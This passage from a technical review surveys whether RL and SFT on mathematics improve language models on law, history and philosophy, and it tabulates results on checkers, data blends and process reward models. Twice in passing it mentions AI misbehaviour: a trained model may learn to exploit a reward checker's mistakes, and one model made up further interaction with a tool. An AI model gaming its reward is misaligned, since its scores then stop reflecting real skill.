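| None (base model) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Calculation and elimination | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Elimination only | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Calculation only | 0.00 | 1.61 |

Favouring elimination alone causes nearly twice as much drift as favouring calculation and elimination together, but it raises scores where favouring both lowers them. If strategy selection works as the theory describes, we cannot predict from the amount of drift whether a score will rise or fall.

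A valid strategy can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose elimination succeeds 60 percent of the time and recall 80 percent. If the base model uses elimination on 50 percent of such questions and recall on 30 percent, these strategies give it the right answer on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 54 percent of them. Using only elimination would raise this to 60 percent, even though the model would lose its most reliable strategy.

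### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the training problems to have no overlap with one another, or at least to have linearly independent features. It also requires that the model can learn the training answers perfectly. It assumes that the features stay fixed during training, although Huan and colleagues measured changes in hidden states. To derive scores from strategies, Cheng and colleagues also assume that mathematics training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new question. They further assume that an invalid strategy always fails, but on a four-option law question it would be right about a quarter of the time by chance.

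The formula for fully converged training is also very sensitive to ties, because calculation and elimination both survive only if they have exactly equal support. Suppose three training problems have overlaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the law question, and both strategies solve all three, so each has support of 0.4. If elimination fails on one of the problems with an overlap of 0.1, its support drops to 0.3, only calculation survives, and the chance of a valid strategy falls from 0.71 to 0. A real training set with tens of thousands of problems would almost never produce an exact tie.

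The formula for unfinished training is more realistic. Suppose training on one mathematics problem raises calculation from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers elimination and recall from 0.4 to 0.1 each. On the same law question, the effect depends on the overlap:

| Overlap | Chance of a valid strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

A second theorem covers SFT, which supports only the strategy that the teacher demonstrated, whereas RL supports every strategy that solves a training problem. If calculation and elimination both solve all the training problems but the teacher always calculates, the chance of a valid strategy on the law question falls to 0.71 after RL and to 0 after SFT. If the teacher always eliminates, SFT raises the chance to 1. In this theory, SFT is riskier than RL but not always worse, because its results depend on the teacher's habits.

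### Evidence for strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues tested whether RL changes the strategies a model uses. They took Qwen3-14B-Base and their version of it trained on mathematics, and collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the matching ones, without being shown which model had produced each answer. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the fall.

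One programming problem is to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. The base model used binary search in eight of its 16 answers, compared all pairs in six and used a third method in two. The RL model used binary search in all 16.

The fall supports the claim that RL concentrates on fewer strategies, though it is much smaller than the collapse that the formula for converged training would usually predict. In the theory, RL only reweights strategies the model already has, but 12.7 percent of the RL model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't clearly contradict the theory, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

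The evidence for transfer between subjects is much weaker. All 240 questions were on mathematics, science or programming, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure the feature overlaps that are supposed to determine transfer. They describe two failures on other tasks, but neither clearly involves a change of strategy. In one, the RL model called a software tool correctly but was marked wrong because it then made up further interaction with the tool. In the other, it wrongly accepted a claim that the magazine *First for Women* was older than *Arthur's Magazine*, which dates from the 1840s.

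Cheng and colleagues also use the theory to explain why SFT harmed Gemma more than Qwen. The teacher was a Qwen model, so its strategies may have been closer to those the Qwen student already tended to use. Drift could explain this equally well, since answers from a related teacher would probably change the student less. Chen and colleagues' results count against both explanations. Their teacher was a Llama model, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama student forgot more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on all three training tasks. After training on MMLU, for example, the Llama student lost 38.5 points on other tasks and the Qwen student lost 14.6.

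### Predictions for the humanities

The drift explanation predicts that RL on mathematics will change humanities scores less than SFT will, and that the subjects with the most drift will lose the most. For questions answered with a single letter, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in accuracy to at most √(KL / 2). If the drift on law questions matched RL's 0.019 on IFEval, accuracy could change by at most 10 points. At SFT's 0.283, the limit would be 38 points. If the model reasons before answering, the limit becomes too loose to be useful, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.019 per token, 100 tokens of reasoning would allow a change of 97 points.

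The strategy-selection theory predicts that results will vary by subject, even between subjects with equal drift. A preference for calculation should help with accounting and hurt on history questions that depend on recall. Law results could improve or worsen, because working through the options helps with some questions while others depend more on knowing the exact rule. The format of the mathematics problems should also matter. Multiple-choice problems reward elimination, which is useful on a multiple-choice law test, whereas problems that require a numerical answer do not reward it.

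None of these studies tests the predictions on law, history or philosophy. Both explanations could be right, with drift limiting how much a score can change and strategy selection determining whether it rises or falls. Researchers could test this directly without training new models, because Huan and colleagues have released their SFT and RL models. They could run these and the base model on MMLU-Pro's humanities categories, measure the divergence in each category and label the strategies in the answers. The results would favour drift if scores fell most in the categories with the most divergence. They would favour strategy selection if scores moved in opposite directions in categories with similar divergence, and the changes in strategy matched the changes in score.

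## Adding non-STEM questions to the training set

One way to make a model better at law is to add law questions to its training set. SFT needs only worked answers, but RL needs a reward for every attempt, and a program that compares two numbers can't grade a paragraph about a breach of contract. Most experiments with mixed subjects use RL, so researchers first had to find ways to reward such answers.

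### Rewarding answers that are hard to check

Rule-based checkers can reject correct answers even when the answers are short and scientific. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a question about the work done in pushing a box. The checker marked the model's answer of 4.9 N·m wrong because the reference answer was written as 4.9 J, which is the same quantity. Of 50,000 sampled answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, the rule-based checker accepted only 22.2 percent.

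Turning every question into multiple choice avoids the problem, because the program only has to compare letters. For *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) used language models to write most of a set of 192,930 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Questions written from scratch had no answer key, so the researchers used the most common answer among several attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also kept open-ended questions, but only those with a reference answer of ten words or fewer. This kind of training can include questions about law and history, but it doesn't reward models for writing a legal argument or a historical essay.

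Ma and colleagues instead trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the final answer of the model being graded, reasons briefly, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. It accepted 78.7 percent of the answers that Gemini had judged correct. This figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it was trained on Gemini's verdicts and the test doesn't count the wrong answers it accepts.

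The better checker made much less difference to the trained model. After 120 steps of training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1 percent on MMLU-Pro with the comparison model as the checker and 58.1 percent with the rules. On the other tests the difference was 1.5 points or less. The comparison model was most useful in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and less useful in economics, where more of the questions were multiple choice.

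A checker model also takes up memory during training, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) therefore removes the checker and trains the model to make the reference answer more probable. It reports results at least as good as those with a checker. *RLPR* (2025) also uses no checker, and trains only on the non-mathematics questions in Ma and colleagues' collection.

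All these methods need a reference answer, but a request for a story or a travel plan has none. In *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026), a judge model first chooses how to assess the responses to each request. It might assess a story as a whole, for coherence and style, but assess a travel plan against a rubric, a list of weighted requirements such as keeping to the budget. It then scores every response to that request between 0 and 1 by the same standard. On three tests of judging, it was correct on 82 to 85 percent of items, compared with 68 to 74 percent when it always used a rubric and 58 to 65 percent when it judged directly. Using this judge in training raised the average score on conversation tests from 42.1 to 45.0.

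### Nemotron-CrossThink's blends

Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on several blends of mathematics and non-mathematics questions. The non-mathematics questions covered physics, chemistry and biology as well as law, economics and social science, so the experiment is not a clean comparison of STEM with non-STEM.

Every run had 650 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each question, so all the blends used the same number of questions and attempts. Each run used about 83,000 questions. Both pools contained more than that, so no blend had to repeat questions much.

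The table shows average scores, in percent, on five general tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, SuperGPQA and AGIEval, which uses questions from human exams) and two mathematics tests (MATH-500 and the competition exam AMC23).

| Training blend | Non-mathematics share | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| Mathematics only | 0% | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
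| More mathematics | 34% | 51.7 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| More non-mathematics | 66% | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| Natural proportions | 67% | 50.5 | 68.5 | 55.7 |
| Non-mathematics only | 100% | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |

The paper's main result is that mixing subjects "boosts average reasoning accuracy by 1.61%" over training on mathematics alone. This is the percentage-point difference, before rounding, between average scores of 52.8 and 51.2 on the five general tests. Across all seven tests the gain is only 0.3 points, because the mixed model was 3 points worse at mathematics.

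Even the 1.61-point gain may be due to chance. The full data set contains about two non-mathematics questions for every mathematics question, so the "natural proportions" blend is almost identical to the "more non-mathematics" blend, with each source's share differing by less than half a percentage point. Yet their scores on the general tests differ by 2.3 points, and the natural blend did worse than mathematics alone. So a single pair of runs can't establish a gain of 1.61 points.

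A second experiment, on a model with a different architecture, makes the gain more credible. Akter and colleagues trained one version of Nemotron-H on the mathematics-only blend and another on the "more non-mathematics" blend, each for 200 steps. The second version scored higher on all five general tests, by 1.9 points on average, but 3.9 points lower on mathematics.

The results by category also favour mixing. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed Qwen model got 20.6 percent more law questions and 13.3 percent more business questions right than the mathematics-only model. These gains are relative; models of this size score around 28 percent in law, so the law gain is nearly 6 percentage points. On AGIEval, the mixed model got 13.1 percent more law questions right, and on SuperGPQA it was ahead in law, philosophy and economics but about level in science.

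The model trained on mixed data also gave shorter correct answers than the mathematics-only model. They averaged 385 tokens rather than 639 on the general tests, and 622 rather than 731 on mathematics. Mixed training seems to have taught the model to write at length mainly where that is useful.

### General-Reasoner and Guru

Ma and colleagues built their training set from questions and answers on educational websites. Gemini attempted each question eight times, and the researchers dropped the questions it always or never got right. About 230,000 remained, covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and finance, with some humanities and social science. The researchers compared training on the whole set with training on its mathematics questions alone.

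| Model and training data | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all subjects | 58.9 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics only | 56.9 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all subjects | 66.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics only | 64.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 48.6 |

The gains of about 2 points on MMLU-Pro and 4 on SuperGPQA appear at both model sizes, so they are better evidence than a gain from a single pair of runs. GPQA-Diamond is less reliable because it has only 198 questions. Elsewhere in the paper, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all subjects scores 38.8 on GPQA-Diamond instead of 34.3.

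The mathematics-only runs had fewer different questions as well as fewer subjects, so the data was not equal in this comparison. That may be why the larger mathematics-only model was 5.3 points worse even at mathematics.

The paper also gives MMLU-Pro scores by subject, including scores for SimpleRL, a set of models that another team trained by RL on mathematics. The SimpleRL scores show directly how training on mathematics affects performance on law, history and philosophy questions.

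| Subject | 7B base | 7B, mathematics (SimpleRL) | 7B, all subjects | 14B base | 14B, mathematics (SimpleRL) | 14B, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 25.5 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 31.9 | 37.2 | 39.7 |
| History | 39.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 44.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Philosophy | 34.9 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Psychology | 54.8 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 58.9 | 55.4 | 75.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 78.8 |

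In law, history and philosophy, the smaller model's average score, weighted by number of questions, rose by 5.2 points after mathematics training and by 7.6 after training on all subjects. The larger model's score rose by 7.1 and 9.8 points. Mathematics training alone therefore produced about 70 percent of the gain from training on all subjects. The two teams used different data and settings, so the exact share means little, but most of the improvement in these subjects clearly didn't require training on them.

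Much of it may not be an improvement in knowledge or reasoning either. The smaller SimpleRL model lost 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, although its MATH-500 score rose from 60.2 to 74.0 percent. It had presumably not become worse at mathematics, so something about answering ten-option questions must have affected its score, and could have affected the law score too.

Researchers also often use the mixture Guru, from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Its six domains are mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulating programs and reading tables. None is law or a humanities subject, so comparing them can't show what non-STEM questions add. Guru's science questions come mainly from Ma and colleagues' collection, which filtering reduced from 232,000 questions to 3,600. *Transferability for General Reasoning*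 (2026), which reuses most of Guru's data, lists 54,400 mathematics questions.

Training on legal material can raise law scores much further. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers continued pretraining a smaller, partly trained model for 100 billion tokens, with court cases, regulations and legal questions added to the data. Its average on LegalBench, a benchmark with over 100 legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7 percent. Part of this gain probably comes from practice at the tasks, because some of the added data closely resembles the test. One data set, for example, has LegalBench in its name and contains questions about whether a contract clause is of a particular type.

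### Training on non-STEM questions and testing on STEM

In Akter and colleagues' experiment, training without mathematics raised the average mathematics score from 44.2 to 63.6 percent, and training on mathematics alone raised it to 74.3 percent. On the general tests, the mathematics-only model also scored 2.1 points higher than the model trained without mathematics, even though the non-mathematics questions were meant to help with those tests. Akter and colleagues conclude that mathematics transfers well and that general questions are "less effective when isolated".

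Changing the answer format removed most of that difference. In the original run, the model had to give both the letter and the text of the correct option, and it got no reward if it worded the text slightly differently. When the researchers asked for only the letter, the non-mathematics model's average on the general tests rose from 49.2 to 51.0 percent, almost level with the mathematics-only model's 51.2. The questions were the same, so the apparent advantage of mathematics may have come largely from its answers being graded more reliably.

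NVIDIA tried the reverse direction at a much larger scale. It trained a specialised version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, to teach reasoning to the final model. This teacher first went through SFT on 40 billion tokens, of which 59 percent were science and other academic reasoning, 24 percent mathematics and 10 percent programming. The SFT model was already strong in mathematics, programming and natural science, so NVIDIA then focused RL on non-STEM subjects such as the humanities and sociology. NVIDIA reports that this RL brought "significant improvements on all domains, instead of just non-STEM".

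The published scores don't separate the effects of SFT and RL. From the start of SFT to the end of RL, the model rose from 85.0 to 88.5 percent on GPQA, from 85.7 to 87.7 on MMLU-Pro and from 84.5 to 92.5 on IMOAnswerBench, a mathematics test. Much of this gain could come from the SFT, which used solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. NVIDIA also gives no results for a version given the same amount of RL on STEM questions alone. Its account is good evidence that RL on humanities questions needn't damage STEM performance, but it can't show that they are better training than more physics questions.

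### Separating the questions from the reward

Models trained on mathematics and models trained on conversation usually differ in their rewards as well as their questions. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from one source, which was either competition mathematics, Ma and colleagues' multi-subject collection, or ordinary chat requests, only 4.4 percent of which concerned mathematics or statistics. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model trained on people's preferences, which was not given a reference answer.

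Every run used the same algorithm and hardware, trained for 60 rounds, and took 2.6 to 3.4 hours. This is the most even comparison among the studies here, although it leaves out the compute used to train the reward model. The figures are percentages. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to an older GPT-4 model's.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
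|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Multi-subject, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-subject, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat raised the MATH-500 score nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but the model trained on mathematics did far worse on open-ended requests than the one trained on chat. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with a model twice the size, with smaller reward models and with a second judge.

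They conclude that gains in conversation need both open-ended prompts and a reward model. The evidence is stronger for the prompts. With the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended. The effect of the reward is harder to establish because chat prompts have no reference answers, so a checker can't be run on them for comparison. On mathematics prompts, where either a checker or a reward model can be used, the choice made little difference to conversation.

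Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also have taught some mathematics. It was trained on a large set of human preferences, and people tend to prefer correct solutions, so a run on chat prompts still includes some mathematical feedback. They did not test law or the humanities, and a chat request about travel is no more like a law exam question than a physics one.

### Conflict between domains

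In other experiments, training in one domain made a model worse in another. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 prompts each from mathematics, chat and instruction following. They trained it on each domain alone, on all three mixed, and on the three in sequence. The table shows average scores in each domain.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
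| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instruction following only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| In sequence: instructions, chat, mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |

Most losses outside the training domain are about 1 point, and for chat a loss of that size is within the variation between repeated tests. The 1.9-point loss in mathematics after chat training is clearer. In the sequential run, the chat stage lowered the mathematics score from 52.7 to 48.1 before the final stage raised it again.

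The mixed model was 1.6 to 2.8 points worse in each domain than the model trained on that domain alone. Too few prompts can't explain the shortfall, because the mixed model was trained on the same 8,000 prompts per domain and three times as many in total. It still beat the base model by at least 5 points in every domain. The domains do conflict in training, but mixing them hurts performance much less than leaving a domain out.

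Zhang and colleagues reduce the conflict by adjusting each update to the weights during sequential training. They multiply the part that points the same way as earlier learning by 1.2 and the part that points against it by 0.2. Together with their judge model, this brought the scores to 62.9, 46.9 and 38.1.

Chat training hurt mathematics performance in Zhang and colleagues' study but helped it in Yin and colleagues', and it's not obvious why. Yin and colleagues went through their prompts 15 times and trained all the weights. Zhang and colleagues went through theirs once, trained only a small set of added weights and limited chat answers to 1,024 tokens, which could have discouraged long solutions. Their domains are kinds of task rather than subjects, so the results don't show that law questions and physics questions conflict.

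### Subject diversity, question format or quantity

The number of training questions explains the least. Akter and colleagues found their gain when they compared training sets of equal size. When they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same kind of blend and removed the questions that a smaller model could already answer, its average over the seven tests rose by 2.2 points, although half of that came from solving three more AMC23 problems. Yin and colleagues' model trained on 5,000 multi-subject questions scored slightly higher on MATH-500 than Ma and colleagues' finished 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 77.0 percent after training on 46 times as many questions.

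Format matters much more. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 250 steps on each of their six sources separately:

| Training source | Type of question | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| NuminaMath | Mathematics, open-ended | 52.1 | 76.2 |
| MATH | Mathematics, open-ended | 31.6 | 78.4 |
| CrossThink-Math | Mathematics, open-ended | 28.1 | 77.2 |
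| CrossThink-QA | General, multiple choice | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Natural Reasoning | General, open-ended | 31.3 | 68.6 |
| MMLU training questions | General, multiple choice | 38.5 | 22.0 |

The three mathematics sources produced almost the same MATH-500 score, but their MMLU-Pro scores differed by up to 24 points. Neither subject nor amount of data can explain that difference. As with the very low scores of some SFT models, the likely cause is that the models gave answers in a form the test didn't accept. Training on multiple-choice questions doesn't always prevent this, since the MMLU training questions also lowered the MMLU-Pro score.

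Question format also complicates Akter and colleagues' main comparison. About three quarters of the non-mathematics questions in their best blend were multiple choice, like most of the general tests, while all the mathematics questions were open-ended. The model trained on the blend even got 7.2 percent more of MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions right than the model trained only on mathematics, despite doing worse on MATH-500.

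In one run, Akter and colleagues came close to holding the question format constant by removing the answer options from the natural-proportions blend, so that every question was open-ended. The resulting model averaged 51.3 percent on the general tests, compared with 51.2 percent for the model trained on mathematics alone. This suggests that subject diversity added nothing, but scores differ too much between near-identical blends for one run to be conclusive.

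The best evidence that diversity helps is that the gains are consistent across two architectures in one study and two model sizes in another. They are mostly between 1.5 and 4.5 points on broad tests, and in Akter and colleagues' results they are largest in law and business, where new subjects should help. The new subjects probably cause some of the gain, but no study has yet replaced physics questions with law questions while keeping the format, difficulty and number the same.

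## Answer checkers trained on mathematics and applied to law, history and philosophy

A language model that writes 16 solutions to a law question will often reach several different answers. A reward model can help choose among them only if it can tell good legal reasoning from bad. Extensive work on step-by-step checkers began in mathematics, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), so many of the checkers now available have never been trained on a legal argument.

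### How a checker changes a vote

Training an outcome reward model requires only one label per solution, while training a process reward model requires one for every step up to the first mistake. Training usually ignores later steps, on the assumption that they are wrong too. In PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematics solutions, people labelled the steps.

A process reward model gives a solution several scores, which a researcher must combine into one. Zeng and colleagues tried the average step score, the last and the lowest, and the lowest worked best. Here is an invented example with five solutions to one law question:

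| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | D | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |

Majority voting returns B, by three solutions to two. Weighted majority voting adds up the checker's scores for the solutions that reach each answer. B gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and D gets 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so D wins. If each solution's score were the average of its step scores, B would win by 1.87 to 1.67, because one bad step counts for less in an average.

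Suppose instead that the checker can't judge law at all and gives every solution a score of 0.5. B then wins by 1.5 to 1.0, as in the plain vote. Weighted voting therefore limits the harm from an uninformative checker, and a gain near zero over the plain vote means the checker contributed almost nothing.

Best-of-N selection returns the answer of the single highest-scoring solution. If the scores are uninformative, this amounts to picking a solution at random, which gives the right answer less often than majority voting does. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, mathematics-trained checkers used in this way did not beat plain majority voting outside mathematics.

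### Mathematics-trained checkers on 14 categories

Zeng and colleagues sampled 150 questions from each MMLU-Pro category and removed duplicates, which left 130 to 150 in each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and each vote used 16 of them. The table shows the accuracy of plain voting in percent and the percentage points that weighted voting added. The first column of gains is for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the mathematics-trained checker that did best in mathematics. The next averages the gains of all five mathematics-trained checkers in the paper, and the last is for VersaPRM, which was also trained on the other categories.

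| Category | Plain voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Average of five | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +2.60 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.97 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.50 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +1.06 | +3.16 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | +1.46 | +0.13 | +3.60 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | +0.67 | +0.11 | +2.93 |
| Other | 55.53 | +0.54 | +0.53 | +3.47 |
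| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.52 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.51 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.10 | +4.30 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.31 | +1.47 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.14 | +0.34 | +2.14 |

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain in mathematics is about seven questions out of 150, and its gain in law is half a question. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 1.3 points in law for this checker, but the detailed results list that figure for another checker, Math-Shepherd. With so few questions per category, most of the gains below 2 points could be due to chance.

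The gains tend to be larger in subjects that need more calculation. Business is the only non-STEM category where the five checkers improved results by more than a point on average, while biology gained as little as history. Engineering is an exception, because it needs plenty of calculation but two of the five checkers made its results worse.

### Retraining on every category

To build VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 other questions from each category, 5,750 in all, and had the same Llama model write 16 solutions to each. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer, marked the first bad step. They then further trained LlamaPRM800K, one of the five mathematics-trained checkers, on the marked solutions.

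Comparing VersaPRM with LlamaPRM800K isolates the effect of this extra training, which raised the gain over plain voting from 0.97 to 7.93 points in law, from 0.47 to 4.30 in philosophy and from 0.67 to 1.47 in history. VersaPRM had trained on all three subjects, so its scores are an in-domain reference and don't measure transfer. The mathematics-trained checker falls short of that reference by 7.0 points in law, 3.8 in philosophy and 0.8 in history.

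Subjects missing from the training data explain at most part of that shortfall. The extra training also raised the gain in mathematics from 3.00 to 6.47 points, although LlamaPRM800K had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. Some of the improvement probably came from training on ten-option questions and on solutions in this Llama model's style.

Zeng and colleagues also trained one copy of LlamaPRM800K on only the mathematics questions in the new set, and another on a random sample of the same size from all categories. The question format and type of labels were the same for both. The copy trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics, so familiarity with the format can't explain the whole gain.

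The mixed copy also did slightly better in mathematics, although its new data contained only about a twelfth as much mathematics. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on other subjects helped it to judge mathematics. Alternatively, a checker already trained on PRM800K may have had little left to learn from more mathematics.

### Scoring the link between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to make a checker less dependent on subject knowledge by having it judge whether each step follows from the one before. The checker is given only the question, the previous step and the current one, whereas an ordinary process reward model is given the question and every step so far.

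The training solutions come from VersaPRM, but GPT-4o mini relabelled them under a much stricter standard, which counts irrelevant steps and logical fallacies as mistakes, along with factual errors. GPT-4o mini found a mistake in 24.7 percent of the solutions that the old labels had marked as entirely correct.

When trained on all categories, ContextPRM beat plain voting by an average of 6.5 points in law, history, philosophy and six other categories outside mathematics and related subjects. The paper gives VersaPRM's gain in the same categories as 2.2 points, but Zeng and colleagues had reported 3.3 with 16 solutions per question, so the size of ContextPRM's lead is uncertain. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM.

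The 6.5-point gain is another in-domain result. More relevant to transfer are the runs that started from LlamaPRM800K and added just one category:

| Added category | Training questions | Average gain over plain voting |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 498 | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 199 | 3.4 |
| Health | 456 | 2.9 |
| Physics | 500 | 1.7 |
| History | 81 | 1.2 |

The paper's explanation is that psychology, philosophy and health involve more logic, while physics and history rely more on knowledge. That is an odd description of physics. The starting checker had already been trained on mathematics, so the physics questions may have added less, and history had by far the fewest questions. The philosophy result is more impressive, because 199 questions improved the checker twice as much as 500 physics questions did.

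ContextPRM's scores also probably depend on more than logical flow. One of the paper's examples is a question about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids. The correct answer is riboflavin, but a step in the solution states that biotin is crucial. VersaPRM scored that step 0.98 and ContextPRM scored it 0.01. The step follows naturally from the one before it, so rejecting it requires some knowledge of biochemistry.

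### Four types of checker

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, examined whether scoring every step helps outside mathematics. They compared outcome and process checkers, each in a discriminative and a generative version. A discriminative checker outputs a score directly. A generative checker writes an assessment of the solution and then gives a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", averaged over ten assessments.

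All four checkers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were trained on Zeng and colleagues' questions and solutions. The table shows percentage accuracy over all 14 categories, using best-of-N selection from 16 solutions by three different models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 57.5 | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| Discriminative outcome | 64.9 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
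| Discriminative process | 64.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| Generative outcome | 70.0 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| Generative process | 64.3 | 67.4 | 73.8 |

The generative outcome checker performs best in every column. In mathematics, by contrast, the same researchers found the usual result that discriminative process checkers outperform discriminative outcome checkers. The best type of checker for mathematics may therefore not be the best for a mixture of subjects. The generative outcome checker is much slower, though, taking 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 for either discriminative checker.

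Lee and colleagues also tested the four checkers on medical licensing questions from MedQA and law exam questions from LEXam. The generative checkers did significantly better than the discriminative ones on both. The outcome version beat the process version on solutions by one model and matched it on solutions by another. The checkers had not been trained on either exam, but their training data had included 456 health questions and 500 law questions.

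### Long solutions and noisy labels

A process checker judges every step, so a long solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. If it has a 95 percent chance of accepting each correct step, independently of the others, it accepts every step of a correct four-step solution 81 percent of the time, but every step of a correct 20-step solution only 36 percent of the time.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for checkers that multiply their step scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors at each step add up:

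E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2*k*ρ)*T*

Here Δ is the error in the logarithm of the solution's score, *T* is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error at one step. The term 2*k*ρ allows errors in steps up to *k* apart to partly cancel, and ρ limits how much they can cancel. If σ² is 0.04 and nothing cancels, the expected squared error is at least 0.2 for five steps and 0.8 for 20. A typical score would be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 after five steps and 2.4 after 20.

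The paper proves that an outcome checker's error has a limit that does not grow with the solution's length. But the proof assumes that the variance of this error has such a limit, which is most of what the paper sets out to show. The measurements are better evidence. As solutions got longer, both process checkers lost accuracy relative to both outcome checkers.

Process checkers also do badly on solutions that contain a mistake but later correct for it. Such solutions made up 15.3 percent of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with steps labelled by people. A checker that has learned to treat everything after the first error as wrong will tend to reject them.

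Noisy labels are a separate problem. Zeng and colleagues found in a manual check that only about 75 percent of their training solutions had correct labels. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative process checker's accuracy fell sharply.

That noise harmed the generative process checker only indirectly. Its training data includes a written assessment only if the step verdicts match the labels, and assessments of long solutions rarely meet that condition. Only 28 percent of the assessments were kept, compared with 51 percent for the outcome version, so the checker was trained on shorter solutions than those in the test.

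Better labels helped only a little. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to replace about 60 percent of the step labels. This raised accuracy by 1.0 point for the discriminative process checker and 0.6 for the generative one. ContextPRM's new labels added 0.8 points outside mathematics and related subjects when used without its new training method.

### A newer checker trained on mathematics

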